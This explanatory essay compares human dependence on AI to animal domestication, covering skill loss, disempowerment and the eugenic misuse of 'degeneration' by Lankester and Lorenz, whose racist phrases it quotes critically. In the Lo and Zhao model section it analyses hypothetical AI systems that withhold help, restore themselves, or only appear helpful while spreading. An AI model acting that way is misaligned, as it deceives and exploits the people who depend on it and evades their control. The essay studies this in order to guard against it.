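The comparison with domestication makes the loss of human skills look too slow and too permanent. People have to learn skills such as reading a scan, and a learned skill can disappear much faster than an inherited trait. It is also easier to restore. The Inughuit regained the kayak from newcomers, whereas teaching could not restore a cavefish's eyes. The relocated bighorn sheep are a better animal comparison, because most of them stopped migrating immediately and later generations learned to do it again.

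### People can see the loss coming

People can test a skill, see that it is declining and require practice, whereas sheep can't notice that each generation is less wary than the last. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed, because constant use of automation could weaken their skills. That advice doesn't prove that pilots kept their skills, but the Turkish school trial is better evidence that prevention can work. In that trial, an AI tutor that gave hints largely avoided the harm that ready-made answers caused.

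People may still fail to act on what they foresee. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to competitors that let AI decide more. It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop paying for training in a task because they expect AI to take it over. A student who gives up studying translation for this reason helps bring about the change she foresaw.

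A mathematical model shows how reliable AI could discourage people from staying independent of it. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Lo and Zhao suppose that people who can manage without AI have fewer children in normal times, by a fraction c, while people who rely on it have none in a generation when it fails. If the chance of failure is p per human generation, the population grows fastest in the long run when the share of independent people is

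f = p / c

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that independence reduces the number of children by 30%, and that 50 generations of AI systems pass in each human generation, each with a 0.2% chance of failure. Then p is about 9.5%, and about 32% of people stay independent. If AI becomes twice as reliable, the share falls to about 16%.

In the model, people also need this independence to restrain AI systems that don't help them. With one set of parameter values, helpful systems spread faster than unhelpful ones only if more than 40% of people stay independent, so 32% would be too few. Lo and Zhao conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals have an incentive to keep.

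Treating independence from AI as an inherited trait is unrealistic, and few AI failures would stop everyone who relied on AI from having children. But a hospital deciding how many doctors to train without AI faces a similar choice. The more reliable its AI system is, the harder it is to justify the expense of that training. A rule requiring the training at every hospital would help, because no hospital would be at a disadvantage for following it.

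### Will people learn new skills instead?

People who stop doing one kind of work may become good at another. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that people have long handed mental work over to tools such as writing, and that this often reorganised their thinking without weakening it. An engineer who uses a calculator may be worse at long division than her grandfather was, but she can attempt calculations that would have taken him months.

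Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move to more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this pattern will continue. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both. If AI could do each new kind of work as soon as it appeared, people would have little reason to learn that work for a living.

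Gutoreva and colleagues also think AI differs from earlier tools, because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do. They worry more about people handing over work without any structure than about people handing over work at all. They recommend that AI systems justify their answers, show uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

New skills won't necessarily help when the AI provider fails. A radiologist may become excellent at supervising an AI system and still be unable to read scans when the system is down.

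### A provider with other interests

A dairy farmer has a reason to keep the herd alive because the farm's income depends on it. An AI provider may have weaker reasons to look after its users, which would leave them in a worse position than the cow. A company can raise its prices, change its system or withdraw it. The Finnish accountants faced this kind of loss when their managers removed the software they relied on.

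Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao's model shows why dependence isn't enough. If helpful AI systems make people richer and more numerous, unhelpful systems also benefit, without using resources to help. Selection favours helpful systems only if people direct their support to them.

Suppose that helping takes a fraction c of the resources an AI system could otherwise use to spread, and that a failure hits every copy of the system with probability p in each cycle of training and use. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Let a be the system's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If people offer no other reward, the share of its activity that selection favours spending on people is

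f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is more than 1. The table gives the results when failures have a 2% chance per cycle and helping takes 10% of resources.

| Accuracy of people's support (s) | AI's capacity to restore itself (a) | Share of activity that helps people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
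| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

In the last row, none of the AI's activity helps people, even though they never support the wrong system and are still four times as good at restoring the AI as it is at restoring itself. The 20% that helps people in the first row might not be enough either, because the other 80% harms them in the model. But if the AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive the human population to zero, because it would collapse when too few people were left to repair it.

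Rewarding helpful systems in normal times works better. If the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours systems that help all the time. Penalties are less reliable when people misjudge which systems are helpful. In one example, a penalty works only if it cuts an unhelpful system's growth by about 12% to 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh the cost of helping. With a stronger one, systems that only look helpful spread fastest, because people sometimes penalise genuinely helpful ones by mistake.

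Lo and Zhao describe these thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. The model is still a good reason not to assume that an AI system will treat people well just because it depends on them.

### Is dependence bad if the supply lasts?

Being unable to make vitamin C does us no harm as long as we eat fruit and vegetables. Some people expect dependence on AI to be similarly harmless, or even pleasant. 虎嗅网's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* ("Is AI domesticating people the next episode of people domesticating dogs?", 2026), a Chinese article, quotes a popular social media post. According to the post, dogs found their equivalent of superintelligence 20,000 years ago, and now there are about a billion of them, most are quite happy, and hardly any have to work.

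Gutoreva and colleagues support dependence differently, by treating tools as part of the mind, and quote a saying that "there is not much thinking you can do with your bare brain". On this view, testing a writer without AI could be as pointless as testing a carpenter without a saw. This is a good reason not to count every failure without AI as a loss. It is less convincing when somebody else controls the tool, because a company can change an AI overnight while people depend on it, which a manufacturer can't do to a saw it has already sold.

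On the other side, Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn of "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves. This could happen without any AI system behaving badly. They also describe a risk that would remain even if AI were always available. People might be safe and comfortable but lose their sense of purpose because AI did every meaningful activity better. That would not happen to everyone, since many people enjoy doing things that a machine does better.

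Dogs are weak evidence that dependence turns out well. Many are strays, and what happens to a dependent animal is largely up to its provider. Even a well-kept dog has an owner who decides where it lives, whether it breeds and sometimes when it dies. A large population doesn't show that a species lives well, either. Chickens far outnumber dogs, but few people would want to live like a chicken on a factory farm.

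Working horses are a less comforting example. According to the article in 虎嗅网, the United States had more than 26 million working horses and mules in 1915 and only 3 million in 1960. Railways at first increased demand for horses, because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the station. Then cars and tractors took over that work too. The economist Wassily Leontief used this history to argue against the belief that new technology always creates enough new work for people.

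A horse in 1960 could have drawn a plough about as well as one in 1915, but farmers no longer needed it to. Horses became rare when their owners stopped breeding them. That would be the most frightening part of the comparison, but it doesn't carry over to people, because employers don't control how many people are born. People's abilities could still lose their economic value without declining, as the horses' did.

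### Losing influence without losing ability

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers can go on strike, and customers can spend their money elsewhere.

Suppose nurses go on strike and the hospital gives in because it can't treat patients without them. If machines could do the same work, the strike would fail, even if the nurses were as skilled as ever. Similarly, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It would have less reason if most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies.

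People might not notice this loss of influence, because they could be getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people keep their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford what they need.

One objection is that people have votes and property whether or not anyone needs their work. Retired people, for example, have a lot of political influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies which profit from AI could use their money to change laws and public opinion. Retired people live in societies that need most younger adults to work, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. The argument is plausible, but it is untested because no society has been in that position.

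Losing skills and losing influence could make each other worse. People who can't do a task are less able to check how AI does it, and people without influence may find it harder to demand training. But the nurses wouldn't regain their bargaining power by practicing, and they could still lose their nursing skills even if they received a share of the profits from AI.

### Lankester's barnacles

The idea that an easy life makes people degenerate is much older than AI, and earlier writers used it to rank people. Shilton and colleagues note that scholars had long compared cultures by how "domesticated" they were, and that racist and eugenic movements later used these rankings as supposedly scientific justification.

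The zoologist Ray Lankester gave the idea an evolutionary form in *Degeneration* (1880), where he defined degeneration as a gradual change in which an organism becomes adapted to less varied and less complex conditions. His example was the barnacle, which starts life as a swimming larva, then attaches its head to a piece of wood and loses its organs of sight and touch. *Sacculina*, a relative that lives on hermit crabs, becomes little more than a bag of eggs.

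Lankester's parasites were real examples of trait loss, but he went on to claim that easy food and safety generally lead to degeneration. He compared the parasites to a healthy man who inherits a fortune and to Rome after it had conquered the ancient world, treating all three as one process. However, a parasite's ancestors lost their legs through genetic change, whereas a rich man may simply stop exercising, and a city's decline depends on its institutions.

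Lankester feared that Europeans might become "intellectual Barnacles". He rejected the theory that all "savage races" had degenerated from civilised ones, but he believed that many had, and he named the Fuegians, the Bushmen and the Australians as likely cases. The Fuegians, the people of Tierra del Fuego, made the elaborate bone-tipped arrows that Henrich describes. Lankester thought science would let people understand the causes of degeneration and avoid them.

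### Lorenz and Nazi racial policy

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist who later won a Nobel Prize, used the idea to support a much more dangerous remedy. He applied to join the Nazi Party in June 1938 and was accepted, according to the encyclopedia entry *Lorenz, Konrad Zacharias*. He then began claiming in scientific papers that studies of animal behaviour were relevant to racial degeneration in people.

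*Which Image for Lorenz?*, a letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, quotes a translation of Lorenz's 1940 essay on domestication. He wrote that "socially inferior human material" could spread through the healthy population and destroy it, because civilisation had removed the natural selection that used to prevent this. He concluded that some human institution had to do the selecting instead. He praised the racial idea behind the Nazi state for what it had already achieved, and used his argument to justify laws against marriage with "non-Aryans".

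Lorenz saw real changes in the bodies and instincts of captive animals, then assumed that the same process explained human behaviour he disapproved of. He offered "decadent art" as an example of degeneration. Kalikow (2020), in *Konrad Lorenz on human degeneration and social decline*, reports that Lorenz applied such ideas to people throughout his career and blamed causes as different as overcrowding, poor nutrition and "race mixing".

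Lorenz was not the only one to make this argument. Brüne (2007), in *On human self-domestication, psychiatry, and eugenics*, describes how psychiatrists had earlier used self-domestication to explain a supposed decline in the genetic quality of whole populations. Social Darwinists, who applied their idea of natural selection to society, wanted to stop some people from having children and encourage others to have them. Brüne traces the Nazi regime's killing and breeding programmes back to these aims. Even if Lorenz had been right about the biology, that would not have justified the aims or the programmes.

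### Comparing without ranking people

Relaxed selection could still affect people, but the history of this misuse shows which mistakes to avoid. One is to treat the loss of a trait as a step backward. Johnson and colleagues advise biologists not to call it "regression", because evolution has no general direction that a species could reverse. Whales, for example, lost their hind legs and became better swimmers. Johnson and colleagues also quote Darwin's note to himself never to use the words "higher" and "lower".

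They argue that examples of trait loss undermine social Darwinism, which relies on the belief that evolution is progress. This only partly answers Lorenz, who thought civilised people were getting worse. His argument depended on ranking people from healthy to inferior, and it could have worked without the belief that evolution is progress. A careful writer should therefore say which ability has declined and how it was measured, and avoid words such as "degenerate".

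Another mistake is to combine evidence about different processes, as Lankester did. The article in 虎嗅网 moves from the smaller brains of pigs and dogs to shrinking human skulls, and then to the brains of people who use satellite navigation. These changes have different causes, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The remedy also has to fit the cause, so radiologists who have lost a skill through disuse need practice. Such a loss would not justify interfering in who has children or treating one group of people as naturally inferior to another.
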